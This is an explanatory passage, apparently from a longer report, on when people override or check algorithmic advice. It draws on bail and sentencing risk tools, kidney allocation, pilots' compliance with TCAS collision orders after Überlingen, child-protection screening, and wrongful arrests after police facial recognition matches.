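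Most of the facts people cite when they want to override are weaker evidence than the broken leg in Meehl's example. The bail algorithm also left out whether a defendant had an out-of-state address, and judges who relied on that fact made worse decisions. Meehl thought that statistical prediction generally did at least as well as clinical judgment. Writing a rule for overrides is difficult because people can feel as sure of a spurious exception as of a real one.

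The evidence comes from tools older and simpler than modern AI, and it points both ways. Angelova and her co-authors cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. They also cite work by Abaluck and colleagues, who found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit, or they may overrate their own judgment when they are the patient.

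People may also override a system because it leaves out something that matters. A bleeding-risk score, for example, doesn't include how much the patient fears another clot. If he understands the danger and wants the full dose, the doctor has a good reason to depart from the recommendation even if the estimate is perfect. The formula for *q* counts an override as right only if it improves the outcome that the system predicts, so if the patient bleeds, the doctor's override still counts as an error.

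Whether predictive accuracy is a fair test of a system depends on the decision. In the bail study, accuracy at predicting misconduct was a fair test because the law let judges consider only that risk. Judges passing sentence may have several aims, and a system that predicts reoffending addresses only one. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. The judges systematically departed from it, which reduced some of its potential harms and some of its benefits.

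People's own values can do damage too. In Kentucky, judges' selective overrides of a bail tool increased racial disparities. When a value applies to a whole group, as leniency towards the young does, officials can build it into the tool or its thresholds, where everyone can see and debate it. That is fairer than leaving it to whichever judge has the case. The argument from values is strongest for things that differ from person to person, like the patient's fear of clots. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* adds that people may regard a human's individual judgment as more legitimate, which would be a reason to allow overrides even if the human is less accurate.

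### Assigning cases instead of allowing overrides

An organisation could decide in advance which cases go to the system and which to a person, instead of letting people override any recommendation. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and it hands over the 100 cases it is least sure of. It would have got 60 of those right. If staff get 75 right, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. If they get only 50 right, it falls to 89%. The change in accuracy equals the share of cases handed over multiplied by the difference between the staff's accuracy and the system's on those cases.

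Compared with free overriding, this limits the damage poor judgment can do and directs people's attention to the cases where they are most likely to help. But the system makes 60 errors in the 900 cases it decides, and nobody may correct them. Those errors will often include broken legs. The cinema formula gives a high probability that the professor will go because it contains nothing about his leg.

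Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of work between their radiologists and the 2019 AI. It gave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Few went to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, because radiologists were bad at combining it with their own judgment. People handled 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis was expensive enough, but the AI decided nearly all of them if a miss cost less than about $100.

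*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) tests the idea on kidney allocation, using a much larger set of past decisions. Nearly 30% of kidneys that American surgeons recover from dead donors never reach a patient. Coordinators normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority. They can skip the order if they expect following it to take too long, but skipping it is unfair to the patients at the top. Pollack and colleagues built a system to recommend when to skip it.

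The system estimates the chance that somebody will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Its designers treated leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order as twice as bad as needlessly skipping the order, so their cost formula recommends keeping the order only if that chance is at least two thirds. Two simple models each produce a 99% confidence interval for the chance, and a model recommends an action only if its whole interval falls on one side of two thirds. If neither model recommends an action, or they recommend opposite actions, the system defers the case for review.

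On 21,574 test kidneys, this procedure decided 93.5% of cases and deferred 6.5%. Both models recommended the same action for 79.4% of the kidneys, and the system was right on 84.9% of those, judging by what had happened to them. For another 14.2%, only one model was confident, and the system followed its recommendation. It was right on only 56.5% or 60.6% of these, depending on which model was confident. A hospital that copied this design should consider deferring these cases too, which would leave people to decide about a fifth of all cases.

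It is unknown whether people would make better decisions about the deferred kidneys. Pollack and colleagues sent them to a more complex model rather than to human experts, and that model was right in 70.4% of cases. The study therefore shows that software can separate easier cases from harder ones, but not that giving people the harder ones improves decisions. Past decisions are also an imperfect standard, since some kidneys that nobody accepted could have been transplanted.

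The study also proposes letting people overrule the system's rules instead of its individual recommendations. The two models relied on 113 readable rules, few enough for doctors to review. In a trial run, an AI agent compared the rules with published research and suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the reverse of 8. It questioned six of those eight because recent studies suggest that kidneys from donors with acute kidney injury do not necessarily fail sooner. Correcting a bad rule fixes every case it covers, so coordinators don't each have to notice the problem and override the recommendation.

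Laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR and the Texas ban on automated refusals of treatment limit how far organisations can leave cases to a machine alone.

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) proposes leaving every decision with the person. The software offers advice only when the predicted improvement in her decision justifies the time she will spend resolving the disagreement. The prediction is based on her strengths and how she has responded to advice before. In simulations based partly on real people's behaviour, this method added more value than ordinary advice. But it needs a lot of data about each expert, and the bail study shows how hard it can be to measure one person's skill.

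A hospital could also assign cases in advance but let staff reopen one if they can name a relevant fact that the system didn't have. In the example above, if they reopened 20 of the system's 900 cases and were right in 15, overall accuracy would rise from 91.5% to 92.5%. The hospital would have to be strict about which facts qualify. If staff reopened 100 cases because of facts like an out-of-state address and were right in 20, accuracy would fall to 85.5%.

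## Do people follow a machine's advice when a rule tells them to?

A rule that requires people to follow a machine's advice can prevent bad overrides only if people obey it. Researchers have measured how well airline pilots, judges and child-protection workers obey such rules. All three groups used tools older and simpler than modern AI, so the results are not evidence about how people treat today's systems. But they show that people's behaviour can differ widely from what a rule requires, for reasons that vary by job.

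### Climb and descend orders

Airliners carry a device called TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft gets dangerously close. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how many seconds remain until each one is closest. Above 20,000 feet, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before that point and an order such as "climb, climb" 35 seconds before it, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

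If both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers coordinate over a data link so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The system reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen or reverse an order. It ignores what air traffic controllers have told either crew. An order is officially called a "resolution advisory", or RA, a misleading name because pilots have to obey it.

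On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic and moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alarm and the main telephone system.

The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the men in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Neither crew had yet told the controller about the TCAS orders, and he repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS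 orders, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's crew did not break a clear rule. Their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it when it contradicted a controller. The Boeing operator's manual clearly put TCAS first. German investigators named the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS order as an immediate cause, but also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international, national and company rules (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

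The accident also shows why this duty leaves pilots so little discretion. The order to the Boeing was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. A pilot who disobeys an order can make it dangerous for the other crew to obey theirs, whereas a doctor who overrides a bleeding-risk score affects only her own patient.

UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a European rule that Britain has kept, now explicitly requires pilots to follow an order immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the order. Procedures from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, impose the same duty, according to the controllers' guide *ACAS*. Once a pilot reports an order, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

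Pilots may disobey an order from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) if following it would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) gives the main examples. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over a TCAS order.

### How often pilots obey

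Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured pilots' compliance with TCAS orders for EUROCONTROL in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They used a year of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Aircraft transmit TCAS orders to the ground, so the researchers could compare each order with what the aircraft did next. They examined 1,176 first orders that lasted at least eight seconds, since a pilot can hardly respond to a shorter one.

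Pilots' responses were scored by two methods. The summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* gives the figures for opposite responses.

| Response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flown as required | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Right direction, but too weak | No separate category | No separate category | 31% | 28% |
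| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |

The share of pilots who did the opposite of what the system ordered comes out as a third or one in a hundred, depending on how it is measured. Method A is based only on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, and how fast, at the moment of measurement. Method B measures how its vertical speed has changed since the order. It allows the pilot five seconds to react and then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of *g*, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second.

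Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS orders a climb at 1,500. The pilot reacts after five seconds, as the system's designers expect. Eight seconds after the order, she has had only three seconds to change the aircraft's path, and it is still descending at about 550 feet per minute. Method A classifies this as an opposite response because the aircraft is still going down, while Method B classifies it as correct. Four seconds later the aircraft is climbing at almost 1,400 feet per minute, close enough to the target for both methods to count the order as followed.

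This also explains why Method A's results improve so much between 8 and 12 seconds while Method B's barely change. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may count too many opposite responses, though they want data from aircraft recorders to confirm it. Their earlier article on the same research (Drozdowski and Michalski 2020, in *What's Going On Up There?*) reported that pilots flew about 40% of "level off" orders in the opposite direction, increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it. Method B's results suggest that most of those pilots were slowing their climb or descent but had not yet finished.

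Method B is the better measure of whether pilots try to obey. By that measure, 86% of them were moving the aircraft in the right direction after eight seconds, although almost a third did so too weakly. Outright defiance seems rare, but a weak response can still leave too little space between two aircraft, so a safety regulator can't treat it as compliance.

The results were worse for orders to climb or descend, which usually demand more of the pilot than an order to level off. Pilots flew no more than 33% of these correctly, whichever method the researchers used and however long they waited. Pilots also responded incorrectly to over half of the reversed or strengthened orders, which TCAS issues when the first order isn't working.

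Radar recordings give only approximate timing, because the tracking software updates every four seconds, and they don't show why pilots responded as they did. A compliance rate that counts only responses to TCAS orders also leaves out flights on which TCAS was set to give warnings but no orders. In a separate two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, 0.6% flew with that setting for at least five minutes. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had chosen it by mistake.

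### Why pilots don't follow

EUROCONTROL had already asked pilots for their reasons in an online survey, reported in its 2017 *Network Manager Operational Safety Study*. Of the 3,800 pilots who answered, 1,321 gave details about the orders they had received in the previous five years. About 15% of this group had failed to follow at least one order fully. EUROCONTROL estimated that pilots had not followed about 11% of all the orders.

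That is far below the roughly 45% that the radar study implies. Some pilots may not have wanted to admit breaking a rule, even anonymously. Many others probably didn't know they had broken one. A pilot who climbs at 900 feet per minute when the order requires 1,500 is likely to remember obeying. Surveys are therefore a poor way to measure compliance with a precise standard, though they are useful for learning why people knowingly depart from it.

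Of the 131 pilots who gave a reason for not following the order, 45% said they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. Another 15% said the order ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were too close to the ground. Fewer than 5% said they didn't trust the system, and fewer than 4% cited a conflicting instruction from a controller, which was the problem at Überlingen. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the departures from orders might have been legitimate.

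A pilot who sees the other aircraft may still be wrong to override TCAS, even if the sighting feels like knowing about the professor's broken leg. The aircraft he sees may not be the one that TCAS is responding to, and even if it is, he can't be sure what it will do next. In one incident that EUROCONTROL reconstructed, the crew of a business jet coming in to land ignored an order to climb because they had seen a small Cessna ahead. They didn't realise that it was descending too. The two aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. If the crew had obeyed, the aircraft would have been more than 250 feet apart vertically.

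The exception for the safety of the aircraft doesn't cover a pilot who just prefers his own view of the traffic. But EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, warned in its safety bulletin *ACAS II* (2013) that crews might read certain manuals as permission to disregard an order because of what they could see.

### Training, monitoring and automatic execution

Almost all the pilots in the survey practised responding to TCAS, usually once a year, but the quality of that practice varied more. Among pilots who had followed a real order, 46% said their instructors warned them in advance when a simulator exercise would include one, compared with 58.5% of those who had not followed an order. EUROCONTROL concluded that surprise in training leads to better responses in the air. That is plausible, because real orders come without notice, but airlines with more realistic exercises may also train their pilots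 better in other ways.

Training also leaves out some of the harder orders. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe a 2016 incident near Sudbury, Ontario, in which two aircraft came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. One captain received an order to maintain vertical speed but flew a different manoeuvre, which company procedures permitted. His airline's simulator exercises had covered only climb and descend orders and their reversals, so he had probably never practised the order he was supposed to follow.

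Airlines can check compliance after each flight from the aircraft's own recorders. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that they do this for every TCAS order and discuss the result with the crew as a learning opportunity. If a pilot hasn't reported the event and the airline's policy protects his identity, only a designated go-between may contact him. The duty to obey is legally binding, but the people who most often learn of a breach have mainly been advised to treat it as a training matter. This is sensible if most breaches are clumsy attempts to obey, because punishment would give pilots a reason to hide them.

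Monitoring has also helped to identify problems with the system itself. After version 7.0 of TCAS II was introduced, monitoring showed that some pilots initially moved in the wrong direction. Version 7.1 replaced the unclear order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". We don't know whether monitoring has raised compliance, because nobody seems to have published comparable rates from before and after an airline started it. It would help if airlines measured compliance in the same way, and IATA planned to add Method B indicators to its shared data dashboard for airlines in 2025.

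The most direct remedy is to let the autopilot carry out the order. Airbus sells a function that does this, and the crew can take over at any time. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews of its A350 and A380 aircraft left the autopilot on for 91% of orders, based on an analysis of more than 130,000 flights. This shows that most crews were willing to let the machine act, but it is not a compliance rate, because a crew that switched the autopilot off could still have flown the order correctly by hand.

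With this function, the aircraft follows the order unless the pilot acts to depart from it. That removes most of the problems of surprise and slow reactions. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, found in a validation exercise that automatic responses brought significant safety benefits whatever share of pilots it assumed would comply. But when Airbus published its article, only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function switched on, though many of the others already had the necessary equipment.

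### Kentucky and Virginia

Judges have much more time to decide than pilots do, but some follow a machine's recommendation far less often. Kentucky had used some kind of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s. In 2011 it made a risk assessment mandatory and made immediate release without a secured financial bond the presumptive default for every defendant the tool rated as low or moderate risk. Under that default, the defendant didn't have to put up money. The judge still made the final decision.

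Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the release rate for these defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the default, it would have risen by 37 points, to 100%. The law achieved about a ninth of that increase, and within a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the reform.

The release rate understates how often judges departed from the default, because it includes defendants who paid to get out. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overrode the default in nearly two-thirds of cases. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, while others almost never did.

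Virginia used risk assessment at sentencing only as a recommendation. Its legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25% of non-violent offenders out of prison or jail. The state's sentencing commission designed a tool for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise have faced prison or jail under the sentencing guidelines. Judges could divert a low-risk offender to probation or another community sentence, or to a short jail term instead of prison.

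After Virginia adopted the tool statewide in 2002, the diversion rate among eligible offenders went from 34% to 33%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance could have raised the rate by up to 25%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion, and individual judges' rates ranged from around 20% to almost 70%. Some judges may have wanted to divert more people but lacked a suitable local programme, although rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

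Both results come mainly from comparing the years before and after each reform, so they don't prove that the tools had no effect. If judges were becoming harsher for other reasons, a tool could have prevented a fall in release or diversion. But there is little sign that either reform did what its supporters expected.

### Elections and political cover

Stevenson and Doleac explain the judges' behaviour largely by how they get and keep their jobs. Kentucky's circuit judges run for election every eight years, and Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints its circuit judges to eight-year terms. Voters may punish a judge if a released defendant then commits a crime, but they are unlikely to notice a harmless defendant who stays in jail. A judge who follows a default of release therefore takes the more visible risk.

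Like the doctor's fear of a lawsuit, this is a personal risk, but an elected judge faces it when releasing someone, whatever the system recommends. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which judges passed harsher sentences as their re-election approached. They also point to New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges. Jail populations there fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment and had the support of two successive governors.

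The elections explanation is probably right in part, but New Jersey is weak evidence for it. The state changed its bail system much more broadly, so the other reforms could have caused the fall. Elections also can't easily explain why, under the same state law, some Kentucky judges granted non-financial release to most of these defendants and others to almost none. Those judges may have faced different local voters, or they may have disagreed about who should be in jail.

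A recommendation could also make release less risky for the judge, who can say that she followed the state's own assessment if a released defendant commits a serious crime. Stevenson and Doleac raise this possibility, and the economist Alex Albright tested it by comparing Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation of leniency with similar cases in which they did not. Albright found that the recommendation itself made lenient bail more likely. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake when they have followed the algorithm's recommendation.

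Albright's finding is consistent with the small overall rise in release. Protection from blame matters most to judges who are already close to releasing someone and does little for those firmly against release, of whom Kentucky seems to have had many. A default can therefore change some decisions while most of the people subject to it continue as before.

Kentucky later took some of these decisions away from judges. Under a statewide court programme, pretrial staff automatically release certain defendants who face minor charges and have low enough risk scores. No judge has to approve the release, which largely removes both the fear of blame and the opportunity to override. These cases are therefore not evidence of whether people follow recommendations, because nobody decides them individually.

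### The Allegheny screening tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, adopted a child protection rule that fell between binding and advisory. When somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, the default was to investigate, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

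In 2022 the Associated Press reported research from Carnegie Mellon University in which workers disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time. This figure covers scores of all levels, so it isn't the override rate for the default alone, but it suggests that the screeners were not simply following the tool.

They also seem to have noticed some of its mistakes. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show the wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied these cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The screeners could hear the caller and look up the family's history themselves, which probably helped. If nobody had been able to override the default, the county would have sent investigators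 to families based on the wrong scores.

Staff therefore still used what they knew, even though they needed a supervisor's approval for an override. The requirement may still have discouraged some good overrides, because a screener has to be fairly confident before she takes a case to her supervisor.

### Matching the remedy to the reason

The compliance rates for pilots, judges and screeners can't be ranked. In the radar study, a pilot who climbs too slowly counts as non-compliant, whereas a Kentucky judge departs from the default only by choosing a different outcome. The reasons for departing can still be compared, and they need different remedies.

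Surprise and lack of time explain much of what pilots do wrong. A larger fine is unlikely to make them react faster, since their own lives already depend on the response. Realistic practice might help, and an autopilot that carries out the order removes most of the difficulty. Neither would have helped much in Kentucky, where judges had time to consider the recommendation and rejected it anyway.

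Disagreement is harder to deal with because the person may be right. The pilot who has seen another aircraft, the judge who thinks a defendant is dangerous and the screener who has read the family's file believe they have information the system lacks. Whether they are right depends on the job, as the evidence on overrides showed. A rule-maker who is confident that they are usually wrong could show them the results of their past overrides, which most never see. Where they are often right, a low compliance rate may not be a problem.

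Incentives can lead people to ignore a rule even when they accept the advice. A judge may privately agree that a defendant is low risk and still demand money bail, because she faces no penalty for ignoring the rule and might lose the next election if she releases the defendant. More training wouldn't change that. Protecting her from blame might, and so might publishing the number of low-risk defendants each judge detains, though voters could reward the harsher judges.

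Exceptions also differ in how much they allow. Kentucky's judges could depart from the default whenever their own assessment differed, so a judge who disliked the default could avoid it without breaking the rule. The exception for pilots is much narrower, but some have stretched "the safety of the aircraft" to include any conflict they think they can handle by eye. Allegheny left the grounds for an override fairly open but required a second person to agree, so the screener at least had to explain her reasons to someone who could refuse.

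## Do people check a machine's advice when a rule tells them to?

It is harder to tell whether someone checked a machine's advice than whether they followed it. A radar recording shows whether a pilot climbed when instructed to, but an officer who checked a recommendation and agreed with it may leave much the same file as one who agreed without checking. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cases in which someone acted on wrong advice, as when lawyers filed invented citations. Police use of facial recognition has produced unusually detailed records of such cases.

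### Why a line-up doesn't confirm a match

Police use facial recognition software to compare an image of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, with a database of mugshots or driving licence photos. The software usually finds similar faces, even if the suspect isn't in the database. American police policies have therefore long told officers to treat a match only as a lead, which they must check by finding other evidence before they arrest anyone.

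Many police departments break their own rules on checking facial recognition matches. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 departments whose records showed what officers did after a match. Fifteen had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". A department that broke the rule once counts the same in this total as one that always did. The reporters had asked many more departments for records, and those that kept good ones may not be typical.

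When officers do look for other evidence, they often turn to a photo line-up. They show a witness a photo of the suspect among photos of people known to be innocent, called fillers, and ask whether any of them is the culprit. In an ordinary case, the police suspect somebody for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a fingerprint or a tip. An innocent suspect is then unlikely to look like the person the witness saw, so if the witness picks the suspect, that is evidence that he is the culprit.

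Facial recognition software picks out a suspect because he looks like the culprit, so he will probably look more like the culprit than the fillers in the lineup do, whether he is guilty or not. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told the Post that "of course" witnesses pick him.

The value of a witness's pick as evidence depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they would pick an innocent suspect only 6% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 71%. If the suspect is a lookalike whom they would pick 40% of the time even if he were innocent, a pick raises it only to 27%. An officer who gives both picks the same weight will be far too confident that the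 lookalike is guilty.

An officer who compares the two photos can also be fooled by a lookalike. Maryland police obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland, after a facial recognition match and their own judgment that she looked like the suspect. She spent six months in jail. The EU AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately, which would catch a careless comparison, but a close lookalike can fool two careful people.

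Even a correct match can lead to a mistaken arrest. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after facial recognition software correctly identified him in a bank's security footage. He had been there that day to cash a legitimate cheque of his own, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Verifying his face again would not have exposed the mistake, but checking the time stamp on the transaction would have.

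Laws don't always make this distinction. Maryland allows a match to support an arrest only alongside "additional, independently obtained evidence", but the statute doesn't specify whether a line-up counts. The American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland urged the state police to make clear in their model policy that it doesn't.

### The known wrongful arrests

According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the ACLU had by June 2026 identified at least 15 people whom American police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after a bad match. The latest was Jalil Richardson, whom the software rated an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. Besides the software match, the only investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up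 shown to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in custody and lost his job and his house.

The Jacksonville sheriff knew the rule. Reporters had asked him the year before about another of the 15 cases, and he said that if anyone offered him a match as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. His office denies that the match was the deciding factor in Richardson's case.

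Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, list the first 14 people wrongfully arrested and attribute at least seven of the arrests to tainted line-ups. In several cases officers also had evidence that they had the wrong person. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

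Two neighbouring police departments in North Dakota responded differently to what seems to have been the same match. A woman had used a false identity to defraud banks in Fargo and West Fargo, and a search with the commercial product Clearview AI pointed to Angela Lipps of Tennessee. According to her lawsuit, as reported in 24 Chasa's *Американка прекара 108 дни в затвора заради погрешно лицево разпознаване с AI*, Fargo police treated the match as a positive identification, while West Fargo police declined to charge her because nobody had confirmed it. She was in custody from July until December 2025, when prosecutors dropped the charges after seeing bank statements that placed her in Tennessee. Fargo has since admitted errors in the investigation. Both departments had the same software and terms of use, so the difference must have come from the people or how the departments worked.

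The count of fifteen is a minimum, because a defendant may never learn how the police found him. According to the Post, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose that they used facial recognition. Clearview has told investors that 3,100 departments use its products, but nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate. The ACLU also represents several of the people on its list and wants much tighter limits on the technology.

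Police do sometimes check matches thoroughly. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used facial recognition but also gathered phone location data and social media posts, and prosecutors obtained more than 1,200 convictions. Those investigators had far more staff and attention than a detective tracing a stolen car.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

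UK police run more than 300,000 searches a year that compare a recorded image with stored photos. A match is supposed to be treated as intelligence, which an investigator must corroborate before acting. In December 2025 the government acknowledged that the search algorithm was biased, but *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* said police were confident that their training and working practices protected the public. The government still asked the policing inspectorate to look into it.

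HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reported in November 2026 after visiting seven forces and the National Crime Agency. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* states that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a facial recognition match. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches. The report, as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, describes a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took "inappropriate investigative action".

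A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the confusion extends beyond a few beginners. A facial recognition match doesn't meet the legal requirements for identification evidence, but Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of the 779 national police database users who responded were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

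Forces are also supposed to audit 1% of their search records, which could reveal whether officers are using the system properly. Two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 had sent in an incomplete return or none at all.

In 2025 the inspectorate itself recommended that police forces require a facial recognition search before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This duty to consult the system is much easier to supervise than a duty to check its matches, because the computer logs every search. A force that adopts a duty to consult without enforcing a duty to check will produce more matches for investigators who don't know what to do with them.

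The inspectors found that some officers fail to check, but they didn't report how often. They also couldn't establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Several of the 16 recommendations concern training and clearer national standards, which are fairly obvious remedies for officers who didn't know the rule.

### Detroit before and after the settlement

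Detroit police have made three known wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches, and have had two sets of rules for using the technology. In 2018 somebody stole several watches from a shop in the city. Police sent a blurry still from the security video to the state police, whose software returned hundreds of possible matches. A trained examiner picked out an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police then put his photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who chose him.

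The contractor had not been in the shop that day and, as the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* explains, had only watched the same poor footage. The software, the examiner and the contractor had all judged the same blurry face, so the police had only one piece of evidence, though it looked like three. The radiologists who counted a faint shadow twice made a similar mistake. A detective left much of this out of his warrant request, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for thirty hours.

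Detroit police had used facial recognition since 2017 but had no policy on it when they ran the search for the watch thief. The city's civilian police board approved one in 2019. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, the policy let officers use the software only for violent crimes and home invasions, required an analyst and a supervisor to verify each match, and prohibited arrests based solely on a match. Penalties for misconduct went as far as dismissal. The policy would have prohibited the search for the watch thief.

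The Williams case mostly shows what happens without a rule, although the report sent to the detective carried a warning in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification. Porcha Woodruff's case is a better test of the 2019 policy. Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 for a carjacking and armed robbery, when she was eight months pregnant. They checked the match only with a line-up, although witnesses and security footage could easily have established that the robber was not pregnant.

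The 2019 policy was binding in that the department could dismiss an officer for breaking it. But it required "further investigation" without specifying what kind, so a detective who had held a line-up could honestly believe he had complied. The threat of dismissal does little to prevent such a breach, because nobody recognises it as one.

Williams sued in 2021 and settled in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which the settlement sets out in full:

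- Officers may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the strength of a match and a line-up together. They need additional reliable evidence that is independent of both.
- Before any photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that independent evidence already connects the suspect to the crime.
- The person who runs the line-up must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition.
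- A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on each match, and two commanding officers must approve in writing before an arrest.
- The report sent with a warrant request must disclose the original image and anything that makes it less reliable, such as poor light or a partly covered face.

The form has boxes for evidence that would justify an arrest, including a DNA match, a fingerprint match and phone records. It also has a box for "witness statements", which a careless officer could still tick after a line-up, though the two commanders ought to notice.

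A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028. During that time Detroit may not weaken the protections, and either side can ask the judge to act on a breach. This gives the rules an enforcer outside the police department, which the 2019 policy lacked. But the court has to learn of a breach before it can act, and someone Detroit police wrongly arrest next year would not be a party to the agreement. That person would probably need to file their own lawsuit or persuade Williams's lawyers to go back to court.

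Detroit police ran 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The department attributes the fall to the new rules, and a lawyer for the ACLU welcomed it as the effect the rules were meant to have. The rules probably do explain much of the fall, because a detective has less reason to run a search when he knows that he will need other evidence anyway and that two commanders will read the file.

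But searches had already dropped by about a quarter from their peak of 136 in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Woodruff's arrest made national news in August 2023, and detectives may have become wary of the software before the settlement. The data also cover only Detroit, with no similar city for comparison to show what would have happened under the old policy.

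A fall in searches isn't evidence of better checking. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, so detectives had at most one match to corroborate that year. Even a perfect check of one match can't show that the rule works. In 2020, about 60% of 115 requests produced a possible match. The share may have fallen because the two examiners now reject weak matches that one would have passed, which would be an improvement, but chance or worse photos could also explain it.

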